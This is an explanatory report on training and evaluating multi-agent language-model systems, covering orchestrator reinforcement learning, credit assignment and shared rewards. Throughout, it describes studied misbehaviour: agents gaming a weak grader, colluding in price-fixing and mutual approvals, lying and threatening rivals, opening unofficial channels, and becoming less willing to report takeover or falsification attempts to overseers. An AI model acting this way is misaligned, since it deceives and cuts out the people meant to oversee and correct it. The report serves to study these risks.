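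Agents can also serve several people badly without such a direct contradiction. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on simulated everyday tasks in which several users share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Depending on the model and the setting, the agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

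No single remedy worked in every case. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents share a budget. Group food orders went better when an agent could not place the order until it had read its messages, and this fixed more failed orders than running them again. The study dates from November 2026, so current models evidently still have trouble when they act for different people.

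### Which failures occur in ordinary coding

The clearest evidence from real software concerns incompatible edits, which hampered Carlini's compiler agents and Cursor's older swarm. Both projects were demonstrations by companies that sell coding agents, but nobody had designed the tasks to cause conflicts. CooperBench uses real libraries, but its developers deliberately chose pairs of features that overlap, so its failure rates are probably higher than those of a project with sensibly divided work.

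Agents have also caused trouble in real projects by making identical choices. Carlini's agents, for example, all worked on the same kernel bug, partly because the test led them all to it. A shared starting point can have this effect even when the agents are not copies of one model.

Suspicion of other agents has also arisen in practice, with a milder outcome than in the migration test. Du and colleagues cite an incident at the AI company Prime Intellect in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code and suspected its subagents of interfering, so it gave its research advisors read-only instructions.

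The evidence about trust comes mainly from simulations. In the closest parallel from working systems, Wang and colleagues found that agents seldom acted on evidence of an earlier error, though this was mostly in research tasks. The pricing game was also artificial. Anthropic's agents coordinated very well in it, agreeing on minimum prices at the expense of simulated customers.

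## How models are trained to work in groups

The wording of the prompt made little difference to how well Anthropic's game-building swarms cooperated. Developers can instead change the model through reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high score. With more than one agent, they also have to choose which agents learn, whether to score the group's result or each agent's own work, and how to divide the score among the agents.

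### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The orchestrator can search the web and run code, and it has two extra tools for delegation. It uses create_subagent to define a subagent with a name and instructions, and assign_task to give that subagent a job.

Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents run on frozen versions of the model that Moonshot AI saved partway through training, and their reports count as outside information, like web search results. The orchestrator learns what to delegate and how to word the assignment.

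Moonshot AI gives two reasons for training only the orchestrator. The first is that when a group fails, the final score doesn't show whether the orchestrator divided the task badly or a subagent made a mistake, and a correct answer can hide a subagent's error. If only the orchestrator learns, training doesn't have to divide the score between them. The second reason is that training is more stable when the orchestrator doesn't have to adapt to subagents that are also changing. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a medical system, where a supervisor learns and its subagents stay frozen.

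The orchestrator and subagent roles are less separate after training. In Moonshot AI's tests of the finished system, K2.5 filled both roles with the same parameters, so training it to orchestrate may also affect how it behaves as a subagent.

### A temporary reward for delegating

An orchestrator that hasn't yet learned to divide tasks will probably do worse with subagents than alone. Training would then reinforce working alone, which leaves fewer delegated attempts to learn from. Moonshot AI calls this "serial collapse" and counteracts it with two extra terms in the reward:

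r_PARL = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The main reward term, r_perf, measures how good the final result is. The orchestrator also earns r_parallel for starting subagents and r_finish for the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these two additional rewards count.

Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1 and both weights are 0.2. (Moonshot AI hasn't published the real values.) Early in training, the orchestrator starts ten subagents, all ten finish, and the final answer is wrong. This attempt scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4, whereas a wrong answer without subagents scores 0. Training therefore encourages the orchestrator to delegate even before delegation improves its answers.

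The orchestrator could exploit r_parallel by starting many subagents with pointless tasks, which Moonshot AI calls "spurious parallelism". The r_finish term makes this less rewarding. If only two of the ten subagents finish, the score falls to 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24. But ten trivial subtasks are easy to finish, so r_finish can't prevent the problem entirely. Moonshot AI therefore gradually lowers both weights to zero during training, until only the final result counts.

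Once the bonuses are gone, the orchestrator needs another incentive to delegate. Moonshot AI provided one by training it on tasks too large for a single agent to finish within a limited number of steps, such as searching many independent sources or downloading many files. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel.

### Counting steps along the slowest path

The limit works only if it counts steps in a way that favours parallel work. Moonshot AI divides a run into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a set of subagents that work at the same time. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent, so the number of critical steps is:

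CriticalSteps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose a task consists of three searches that take 8, 5 and 3 steps, followed by one step to write the answer. The orchestrator takes one more step to assign the searches.

| Arrangement | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 17 | 17 |
| Three subagents do the searches | (1 + 8) + 1 = 10 | 18 |
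| Three subagents, plus one with a needless 3-step search | (1 + 8) + 1 = 10 | 21 |
| Four subagents, with the longest search split into two of 4 steps | (1 + 5) + 1 = 7 | 18 |

With a limit of 12 critical steps, the single agent would run out of steps before it finished, while all three groups would succeed. The needless subagent brings no benefit, but it adds no critical steps either. Counting critical steps therefore encourages the orchestrator to finish quickly, but not to limit the total amount of work, which users still pay for. According to Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a swarm task typically uses several times as much credit as a single-agent task.

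### What the Kimi swarm achieved

During training, the orchestrator's accuracy and the amount of work it ran in parallel rose together. Moonshot AI then compared the finished swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (filling in large tables from many sources) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
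| Moonshot AI's own swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp probably comes from fresh context windows rather than teamwork. A single K2.5 agent that discarded its history whenever its context grew too long scored 74.9%, which reduces the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The swarm also had more room to work, since its orchestrator could take only 15 steps but each subagent could take up to 100.

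The speed results are clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. Its advantage grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%, presumably because a fuller table requires more sources.

These comparisons can't show how much PARL contributed, because Moonshot AI didn't include an untrained orchestrator with the same subagents. The benchmarks also test searching, reading and writing rather than programming, and Cursor's and Anthropic's projects showed that the parts of a program are harder to separate than the rows of a table.

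Moonshot AI released the next version, Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026. It raised the maximum number of subagents from 100 to 300 and the maximum number of tool calls from 1,500 to more than 4,000. Moonshot AI describes K2.6's training in the same terms as before and still reports a maximum speed-up of 4.5 times. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on training groups of agents, K2.6 also added a preview called Claw Groups, in which agents from different companies can work together with people. Zhang treats the higher limits as evidence of what the product can run, not of a new training method.

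### Training the subagents as well

Other methods also change the subagents' parameters. Most build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same task several times and training compares each attempt's score with the average. The "group" is this set of attempts, not a group of agents.

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, introduced M-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to a main agent and a subagent that run on separate models. The main agent's reward depends almost entirely on whether the final answer is correct. The subagent's reward has three parts: 0.1 for a valid format, 0.4 for a correct final answer from the main agent, and 0.5 for another model's rating of how well the subagent handled its subtask.

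With these weights, a subagent that does excellent work in a failed run scores 0.1 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.6, while one that does useless work in a successful run scores 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5. Hong and colleagues call the balance crucial. More weight on the final answer would make the subagent's score depend too much on the main agent's mistakes, but if the judge's opinion counted for more, the subagent could learn to impress the judge without helping the main agent.

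The number of times the main agent calls the subagent varies between attempts, so some attempts produce more subagent training records than others. Hong and colleagues randomly copied or dropped records until every attempt contributed eight. If the main agent called the subagent only twice in an attempt, each of those two records counts about four times.

Hong and colleagues found that training both the main agent and the subagent gave better results on three web research benchmarks than training only the main agent, which in turn did better than training a single agent. This is direct evidence that freezing subagents can worsen results. But the models were much smaller than K2.5, whose subagents may have had less to learn.

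In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a single small model for the lead agent and all its subagents, so training in either role updates the same parameters. Every agent in a run receives the same score, based mainly on whether the final table is correct. They tested the model on WideSearch with and without training, and with and without subagents.

| | Before training | After training |
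|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1% | 28.1% |
| Lead agent with subagents | 31.2% | 40.0% |

Training added 8 to 9 points both with and without subagents, and subagents added 11 to 12 points whether or not the model had been trained. The trained group nearly matched the 41.3% scored by DeepSeek-R1, a model about 170 times as large, working alone. These scores give credit for each correct cell, but the group got an entire table right in only 0.4% of attempts.

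Training made a larger difference when the lead agent had many subagents. The untrained model did worse when the number of subagents rose to ten, probably because their conflicting reports overwhelmed the lead agent, while the trained model continued to improve. Xu and colleagues also tried using the trained model for only the lead agent or only the subagents. Each change improved the score by a similar amount, and using the trained model for both worked best.

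A shared score can also encourage needless delegation. A run with ten subagents produces eleven records, so without correction it influences training far more than a run with none. Xu and colleagues found that lead agents then tended to keep starting subagents without improving the answer. They fixed this by averaging over the agents in each run, which gives every run the same total influence. They also barred subagents from starting their own subagents, because doing so made training very unstable.

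### One update, step by step

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents Multi-Agent GRPO (MAGRPO), the simplest method to follow in detail. Two small models write a Python program together without communicating. One writes a helper function, and the other writes the main function that is meant to use it. Each model has its own parameters, but both receive the same reward.

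The pair attempts each task G times. If R(g) is the total reward, or return, for attempt g, its advantage is the return minus the average for all G attempts:

A(g) = R(g) − [R(1) + … + R(G)] / G

One of their tasks is to write a function that finds the nth Fibonacci number that is also prime. Suppose the helper writes the code that checks whether a number is prime, and is equally likely to write a correct version or one that wrongly treats 1 as prime. The pair makes four attempts, and the average return is 0.5 on a simplified scale from 0 to 1.

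| Attempt | Helper function | Main function | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | Starts at 2, so the flaw never matters | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Correct | Counts wrongly | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | Correct | Too slow for some tests | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 4 | Flawed | Starts at 1, so the flaw matters | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Training then adjusts each model separately. For model i with parameters θᵢ, it calculates

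J(θᵢ) = average over attempts of A(g) · log(probability of model i's response in attempt g)

and moves θᵢ a small step in the direction that increases J. This makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

A real model has billions of parameters, but a single one is enough to illustrate the step. Let the probability of the flawed helper be 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50% when θ is 0. At that point, a small increase in θ raises the log probability of the flawed version at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of the correct version at the same rate. The slope of J is therefore:

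[0.5 × 0.5 + (−0.3) × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−0.5) + (−0.3) × 0.5] / 4 = 0.05

With a step size of 1, θ rises from 0 to 0.05, and the probability of the flawed helper rises from 50% to about 51.2%, mainly because its partner happened to write a good main function in the first attempt. Over many attempts the effect should reverse, since a correct helper works with more versions of the main function. Training on a shared reward can therefore produce the right behavior, but it may need many attempts.

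Liu and colleagues found that the method worked best on tasks that divide naturally. On a set of such tasks, two untrained models passed 40.1% of the tests and the trained pair passed 71.2%. A single trained model about as large as the two combined passed 66.7%. On HumanEval, an older set of programming problems that are often too simple to divide, the trained pair passed 61.6% and the single trained model 65.6%. Extra rounds with error reports raised the pair's scores to 75.0% on the first set and 68.4% on HumanEval.

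The reward included a bonus when the main function made proper use of the helper. The cooperation score rose from about 24% to 84% on both sets of tasks, partly because of the bonus. In some cases, the main function included backup logic in case the helper failed, much like the lucky first attempt in the example.

### Why the signal gets noisier in larger groups

The more agents share a reward, the harder it is to detect what any one of them contributed. Suppose each agent does one part of a job and gets it right half the time, and the group's score is the number of correct parts. An agent that gets its part right adds 1 to the score. The rest of the score typically varies around its average by 0.5 with one teammate and by 5 with 100 teammates, so training would need about 100 times as many attempts to measure the agent's contribution equally well in the larger group.

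The problem can be much worse when the parts depend on each other. If a program works only when every part is correct, an agent's work affects the score only when all its teammates succeed. If each teammate is 90% reliable, this happens about 35% of the time with ten teammates but only about 0.003% of the time with 100, so in the larger group, good and bad work by that agent would almost always earn the same score.

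MAGRPO subtracts the average score, which distinguishes good attempts from bad ones but doesn't show which agent was responsible. M-GRPO and WideSeek-R1 also divide by the spread of the scores, which puts tasks on a common scale but still doesn't identify the responsible agent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their shared score can't distinguish a lead agent's bad plan from a subagent's bad search.

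Credit assignment means working out who or what deserves credit for a result. Zhang analyses it through orchestration traces, which record a run as a network of events, with links showing which events led to others. The events include each time an agent starts a subagent, sends a message, uses a tool or combines results. Credit can go to choices about whom to involve and what to tell them, as well as to the kind of steps found in a single agent's record.

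Zhang argues that longer traces have the same problem as larger groups. If training gives every event in a run of 1,500 steps the same credit, the few that mattered are hard to identify. A message that points out a fatal flaw in the plan may save the run but get no more credit than a routine one. Zhang makes this argument qualitatively, without deriving a rate, because the effect depends on the task. The survey also cites experiments in which ordinary GRPO became unstable when researchers applied it to several agents.

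Running more attempts reduces the noise, but each one takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues needed about 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to train a model with only 4 billion parameters, and running the agents took nearly 90% of the time in each training step. K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and can start ten times as many subagents at once.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

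A more precise way to assign credit is to compare the group's result with what it would have been if one agent had acted differently. A difference reward does this directly:

Dᵢ = score of the group − score of the same group with agent i's action replaced by a default

In the example with 101 agents, replacing one agent's correct part with an incorrect one lowers the score by exactly 1 no matter how the other 100 perform, because their variation appears in both scores and cancels out.

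If the default is a correct helper, the difference reward in the Fibonacci task no longer credits the flawed helper for its partner's good work. In the first attempt, the return would still have been 1.0 with a correct helper, so the flawed one gets 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 instead of +0.5. In the fourth attempt, a correct helper would have raised the return from 0.2 to 1.0, so the flawed one gets 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8.

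Choosing a sensible default is harder when the action is a long piece of text. A counterfactual baseline instead uses an average over everything the agent might have done, weighted by how likely it was to do each thing:

Aᵢ = score of the group − average score over agent i's possible actions, with the other agents' actions unchanged

The helper was equally likely to write either version, so the baseline in the fourth attempt is (0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.6. The flawed version therefore gets 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 in that attempt and 0 in the first, as before. The score shows whether the agent's choice was better or worse than its usual behaviour in the same situation.

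Both methods require scores for events that never happened. Testing how a run would go without each of 100 subagents could take 100 extra runs for every original one. A developer can train another model to predict the missing scores, but the predictions may be wrong. Subagents also affect each other, since a different report from one might have led the orchestrator to start different subagents afterwards.

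Zhang points out that an orchestrator's decision to start a subagent is especially hard to judge. The record shows what happened after the subagent started, but not what would have happened without it. If the orchestrator delegates mainly on hard tasks, comparing runs with and without subagents would make delegation look worse than it is.

### Changing one line of the plan

*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made such comparisons practical by testing parts of a plan instead of whole agents. Its orchestrator writes a complete plan before any work begins. For each agent, the plan gives a duty, a capacity level that determines which model the agent runs on, and a list of the other agents whose results it will receive. As in PARL, only the orchestrator is trained.

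After the group has carried out the plan, COLLATOR changes a single entry. It may remove one agent's access to another's result, replace a specific duty with a generic one, or move an agent to the next lower capacity level. It then runs the changed plan and calculates the difference in reward:

ΔR = reward for the original plan − reward for the changed plan

Suppose a plan assigns a strong model to check some arithmetic, and a weaker model gets the same correct answer with fewer tokens. The plan with the weaker model earns a higher reward, because COLLATOR's reward includes a bonus for saving tokens. Training then makes the lower capacity level more likely and the original one less likely, without directly changing the rest of the plan. It ignores very small differences in reward and limits the effect of very large ones. To save computation, COLLATOR tests only a sample of possible changes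 and reuses the work of agents that a change doesn't affect.

The orchestrator learned most of its skill from ordinary GRPO, which gives the same credit to every word of a plan. On three benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, GRPO raised accuracy by 5.9 to 11.8 percentage points over a model trained only on example plans. Adding the comparisons raised accuracy by another 0.8 to 1.2 points. They had a larger effect on the agents' token use, which fell by 10% to 32%.

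COLLATOR had the best average score of the methods tested, 90.7% compared with 88.5% for the next best. On the 124 HumanEval programming problems, though, it led by only one problem (84.7% to 83.9%). The tasks were also short questions with known answers, and repeating even part of a coding run that lasts for days would take far more computation.

COLLATOR assigns credit to choices in the plan, not to what the agents do while carrying it out. Zhang surveyed 84 works and found only one method that assigns credit to individual messages by estimating their effect. None of the surveyed methods explicitly trained agents to decide when to stop, although Lyu and colleagues found that coding agents working alone often stopped too early.

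### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

In Zhang's survey, which covers material published up to 4 May 2026, Moonshot AI is the only company that had described using reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator for a commercial product. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had explained how Codex and Claude Code start subagents and collect their results, but not whether they trained their models to do this well. Anthropic's account of its compiler project, for example, describes the harness and the tests but not how the model learned to work in a group. OpenAI has since reported side effects of training agents to work together, in connection with the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face.

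The published product details omit the main design choices: whether the companies freeze the subagents or update every agent, whether teammates share a reward, and how large the groups are during training. These choices determine what an agent can learn from its teammates' success. A frozen subagent learns nothing from the group's score, while one that receives a shared reward may learn to cooperate, or to let others do the work.

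The models' behaviour also doesn't show whether they were trained in groups. Claude Mythos 5, for example, reached truces with rival agents far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Anthropic's training of the newer model in groups may explain the difference, if it happened, but so could better general reasoning or training on other kinds of tasks.

Even Moonshot AI's account is incomplete. It gives the form of the reward but not the weights or how quickly they fall to zero, and Zhang concludes that outsiders couldn't reproduce the training. Zhang also points out that a model learns to delegate through a particular harness, with its own tools and instructions. A different harness changes both the information the model receives and the actions it can take, so the model may not delegate in the way it learned to.

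## What a shared reward teaches each agent

Sharing a reward changes which actions benefit an agent. An agent rewarded only for its own answer gains nothing by helping a teammate. If it receives the group's average score instead, it may get a higher reward by abandoning its own task to help a teammate.

### When a sacrifice pays

Suppose n agents each have a task of their own and score 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each agent's reward is a mixture of its own score and the group's average:

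reward = (1 − t) · own score + t · average score of the group

The number t sets how much the agents share, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everyone receives the same reward). Now suppose one agent stops its own work to test an idea for the others. This lowers its own chance of success by p and raises each of the other n − 1 agents' chances by d. On average, its reward changes by:

−(1 − t) · p + t · [(n − 1)d − p] / n

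When t = 0, the change is −p, so the sacrifice never pays. When t = 1, it pays if (n − 1)d is greater than p, which means that the others together gain more than the agent loses. In between, it pays if:

t > np / [(n − 1)(p + d)]

With five agents, p = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the others gain 0.4 in total and the helping agent loses 0.3. The group benefits, but the agent itself benefits only if t is above 1.5 / 1.6, or about 0.94. Even with t = 0.9, it would lose 0.012 by helping. The threshold is lower in a larger group because the help reaches more agents, but in this example it never falls below 0.75.

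A sacrifice of this size is therefore worthwhile only when the agents share nearly all of their reward. Some training methods, such as WideSeek-R1 and MAGRPO, share all of it. Training can reinforce such a sacrifice even if the agents never calculate its benefit. But the average gain in the example is only 0.02 even when t = 1, so it might take many attempts for the gain to become detectable in training.

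A smaller gain for teammates justifies an agent's sacrifice if the group's reward depends only on its best result rather than its average. Suppose four teammates each have a 50% chance of success. All four fail only once in 16 attempts, so a fifth agent's 30% chance adds less than 2 percentage points to the group's chance. Giving up that 30% is worthwhile if it raises each teammate's chance by about 4.3 points, compared with 7.5 points when the reward depends on the average.

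OpenAI used the mixed formula for OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls t "team spirit". Each of the five agents controlled one hero, losing 1 point if the hero died and earning 0.006 points for each unit of gold it collected. If a hero died so that its four teammates could each collect 100 gold, its agent's reward would change by −1 with no team spirit and by +0.28 with full team spirit, counting only deaths and gold. OpenAI ultimately wanted full team spirit, but lower values gave each agent a clearer signal early in training, while it was still learning to fight. OpenAI Five was not a language model, so this example is not evidence about Codex.

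### Sharing information

A shared reward can teach agents to share information. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a private number and asked the group for a sorted list of all four numbers. The group succeeded if any agent submitted the correct list. Groups trained with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for groups in which each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list.

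An agent that sends its number helps its teammates but not itself. Under individual rewards, more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. Under the shared reward, in about 80% of groups, each agent learned to send its number exactly once. In both cases the agents shared one model's parameters, which was not enough on its own to make them cooperate.

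Sharing the reward made no significant difference in a second task, in which agents searched separate copies of a maze and any of them could find the exit alone. These agents had also started from examples that included messages, so they didn't have to discover communication. Both experiments used very small models and one training run per condition.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 120 billion parameters. A "CEO" agent hired up to eight specialists, all copies of the model, and every agent received the same credit for the group's result. The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60% during training. In one late run, a specialist noticed that a shared folder still lacked a prediction model, asked the teammate responsible how it was going and offered to help.

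Telling agents to cooperate doesn't reliably make them do so. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight widely used models in a game where agents lost nothing by sending information and were told to maximise the group's success. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible performance, while others stayed below 20%, in part because they withheld information their teammates needed.

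### Accepting assignments and giving up tasks

If training scores subagents on the group's result, they learn to accept assignments because doing so helps the group succeed. Suppose the group succeeds 60% of the time when subagents do what the orchestrator asks, and 40% of the time when they choose their own work. Training will then favour obeying the orchestrator. If every assignment in training comes from a legitimate orchestrator, the subagents also have no reason to learn to check who sent it.

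The evidence from trained systems is less direct. In Avalon-M1's software projects, the share of plans that split the program by component fell from 71% to 36% during training. The share in which one agent wrote most of the code and others tested or reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. More agents evidently took supporting roles, but Zarov and colleagues didn't measure whether they became less willing to refuse an assignment. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes subagent training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another.

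An ordinary subagent has no score of its own, because only the main agent's final answer counts. This means p is 0 in the formula, and any useful help raises the subagent's reward whenever t is above 0. It loses nothing by dropping its assignment for something more useful to the group. This kind of training could teach it to serve the group, but it never has to choose between the group's score and its own.

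Some subagents are scored partly on their own work. M-GRPO, for example, gives the subtask more weight in the subagent's reward than the main agent's final answer. A subagent that could earn full marks for its subtask would therefore never gain by abandoning it completely, however much that helped the main agent.

Training can directly reward an agent for sacrificing its own score only if each agent submits an answer that is scored. Anderson notes that public information about the leading companies shows only subagent training. If one of their agents gives up its own score for others, it may have learned to do so in undisclosed training or carried over habits from subagent training, but both explanations are conjecture.

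### Looking for teammates, or leaving them the work

If information from teammates raises the reward, agents have an incentive to look for teammates. Whether they go on to look for others outside their official channels depends on how that habit generalises. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that some agents improvised unofficial channels during training, and attributes this to generalisation from training with an official collaboration tool.

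A shared reward can also encourage free-riding, in which an agent leaves the work to others and still gets the reward. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) applies the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of why this happens in teams. Suppose some work reduces an agent's reward by 0.1 but produces a benefit of 0.4, shared equally among a group of five. The agent's share is 0.08, so doing the work leaves it 0.02 worse off even though the group gains. Training can remove this incentive by spreading the deduction across the whole group, as Jha and colleagues did for tokens.

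Even when effort isn't penalised, an agent may never learn to contribute if its partner can do everything. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports this with small models in Overcooked, a cooking game. Training raised the team's average from 0 to 6.21 deliveries, but one agent did the work while the other idled. The agents coordinated only when the kitchen's layout required it. The same method produced a real division of labour in another game, so a high team score doesn't show whether everyone contributed.

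### Shorter messages

Agents have a reason to write shorter messages if using tokens or time reduces their reward. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, a successful group that used half its token allowance received a reward of 0.875 instead of 1. The agents in the number task learned to send fewer messages than those trained in other ways. In Avalon-M1, reasoning became terser during training, but the agents used more computation to communicate. A deadline gave them a reason to save time, but messages that helped them work in parallel could still be worth sending.

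A short message can be clear, as when an agent announces "42" once, but agents trained together might develop abbreviations that only they understand. The blog post *glimpses of superintelligence* describes the messages from the July incident as compressed but still readable, and conjectures that messages written for other agents may eventually become impossible for people to understand. Anderson also expects that pressure to use fewer tokens and turns will make communication harder to monitor. Neither source presents an experiment in which this happened.

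### Rewards for contributions and for winning

A developer could instead reward each agent for its own contribution, or for beating the others. Either choice changes which actions increase an agent's reward. The table compares three rewards for a group of five agents, in which one agent considers three actions. The agent can help with the same loss to itself as before, lower each teammate's chance of success by 0.1, or claim credit for a piece of a teammate's work worth 0.1.

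| Reward | Help | Hinder | Claim credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's average score | +0.02 | −0.08 | 0 |
| The agent's contribution, as a grader sees it | −0.30 | 0 | +0.10 |
| The agent's score minus the others' average | −0.40 | +0.10 | +0.125 |

The second row assumes that the grader detects only the agent's own results. A perfect measure of contribution would credit the agent for helping and wouldn't reward false claims. Real graders make mistakes, so Anderson expects contribution-based rewards to encourage agents to claim others' work and hide their own. For example, research agents that can see each other's code might make their own hard to follow so that nobody else can build on it. Anderson bases these predictions on the incentives and cites no trained system that behaves this way.

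A related problem appeared when Park, a Stanford student, trained teams of three agents to write code for a weaker model to grade (*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*). The grader read the agents' conversation and code but not the tests. Park changed only how the agents divided the grader's reward. Whether they shared one score or each received a separate grade, the average grade was 0.25 higher than the share of problems the code solved. In one case, the grader praised a team's discussion and peer review even though the team's code failed every test.

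Crediting each agent only for the difference it made to the grade reduced this gap to 0.03. Teams credited this way solved 60% of the problems, compared with 50% under the shared score and 48% under separate grades. The experiment shows that individual grades can be just as easy to exploit as a shared one. Park found little free-riding and didn't test whether agents claimed each other's work, so the experiment doesn't show that individual grades turn teammates against each other.

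The evidence is stronger that agents trained for their own benefit learn to exploit others. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning in groups turned cooperative models into opportunistic ones that could exploit even advanced commercial models. The researchers adapted another training method that accounts for how other agents learn, to encourage cooperation without making the models easy to exploit.

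Competition can also lead rivals to cooperate against someone else. Anderson describes how Claude models lied, threatened competitors, refused refunds and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation where agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training that made the models resistant to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without that material. This links the behaviour to training, though not specifically to a reward for beating rivals.

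### When cooperation becomes collusion

The members of a cartel share information, keep agreements and give up short-term gains for each other's benefit, as good teammates do, but their customers call it collusion because the sellers were supposed to compete. Agents that exchange answers during a test use the same skills as agents that exchange bug reports on a shared project, but their overseer, the person or company responsible for them, wanted them to work separately on the test. On this view, collusion is cooperation that the overseer did not want, so training that makes agents better at one can make them better at the other.

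Defining collusion instead as a secret agreement would give developers a clearer rule to teach, because they could require agents to disclose their agreements, but it would miss cases where agents break a rule together openly, for instance on a message board that nobody is reading. A ban on cooperating against anyone would be too broad, since a reviewer that reports another agent's cheating is cooperating with the user against that agent. Besides learning how to cooperate, agents therefore need to learn when cooperation is allowed, which a reward based only on the group's score doesn't teach.

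### Why the habit can outlast the reward

After training, the agent usually works without a reward, but its parameters still contain what it learned. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) calls this an "emulated stake", meaning that the agent acts as though something mattered to it.

A shared reward could also teach a model either to help other agents in general or to help only those that share its score. If agents always share a score in training, both habits lead to the same actions and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. The habits differ only when the model later meets agents with separate scores. A developer could teach the difference by including such cases in training. About 20% of Avalon-M1's training runs used a single agent, but those runs couldn't teach it because there were no other agents to help or ignore.

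Some models can tell whether helping a partner will increase their own reward when someone states the payoffs. In one of Malenfant's experiments, an agent could keep a reward of 0.35 or give it up and pay a fee to discover a hazard that threatened its partner. Malenfant told the agent what share of the team's reward it would receive, and helping earned it more only if that share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below this threshold and always did when it was just above.

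Claude Fable 5 helped its partner in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Its explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and put its partner's safety first. An agent's willingness to sacrifice its own score therefore doesn't prove that it was trained with a shared reward.

Agents may keep up a habit even after being told that the reward for it has ended. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work and allowed them to approve it only after reading a complete log. The log was always too long for the messages they could send, so any approval broke the rule, but approving usually earned more reward than following it. Once a pair had started approving work anyway, Cahyono told the agents that the reward had stopped. Depending on the model, both agents still approved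 each other's work in 56%, 97% or 100% of later rounds.

Erasing both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every case. The behaviour had depended on the record of earlier rounds, not on any change in the models' parameters, so the experiment is only an analogy for training. A habit learned through reinforcement learning is stored in the parameters and would remain after the memories were erased.

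### Testing the trained model in new situations

Zarov and colleagues tested more directly whether habits learned under a shared reward carry over. They saved ten versions of Avalon-M1 between training steps 50 and 200, then ran each in games and scenarios outside its training. If the model had simply learned to put the group first, it should have become more cooperative in these games as training continued, but it often didn't.

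In one game, agents chose how much of their money to put into a common fund. Average contributions were about 50% at step 50, rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended near 50%. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. In another game, agents could take a small guaranteed payoff or try for a larger one that required six of the eight agents to cooperate. The share who tried to cooperate fell from 98% to 56%. More agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but their reasoning didn't become more openly selfish.

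In a third scenario, eight agents were trapped underwater with enough air for six, so two had to leave and die to save the rest. Enough agents left in every run up to step 190, and unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. But in 2 of the 30 runs at step 200, most of the agents chosen by lot refused to leave, nobody else volunteered and the air ran out. Agents were already sacrificing themselves at step 50, so later training seems to have made the sacrifices less wasteful rather than more common.

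The largest changes concerned people outside the group. Zarov and colleagues gave the agents opportunities to take control from a human committee and to join a cyberattack, and asked them to sign a falsified safety report. No agent took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% refused to sign. But agents became less likely to tell anyone:

| Whom the agents could tell | Measure | Step 50 | Lowest point | Step 200 |
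|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector, about taking control | Runs with a report | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| The evaluation team, about the cyberattack | Runs with a report | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| A regulator, about the safety report | Agents who reported | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |

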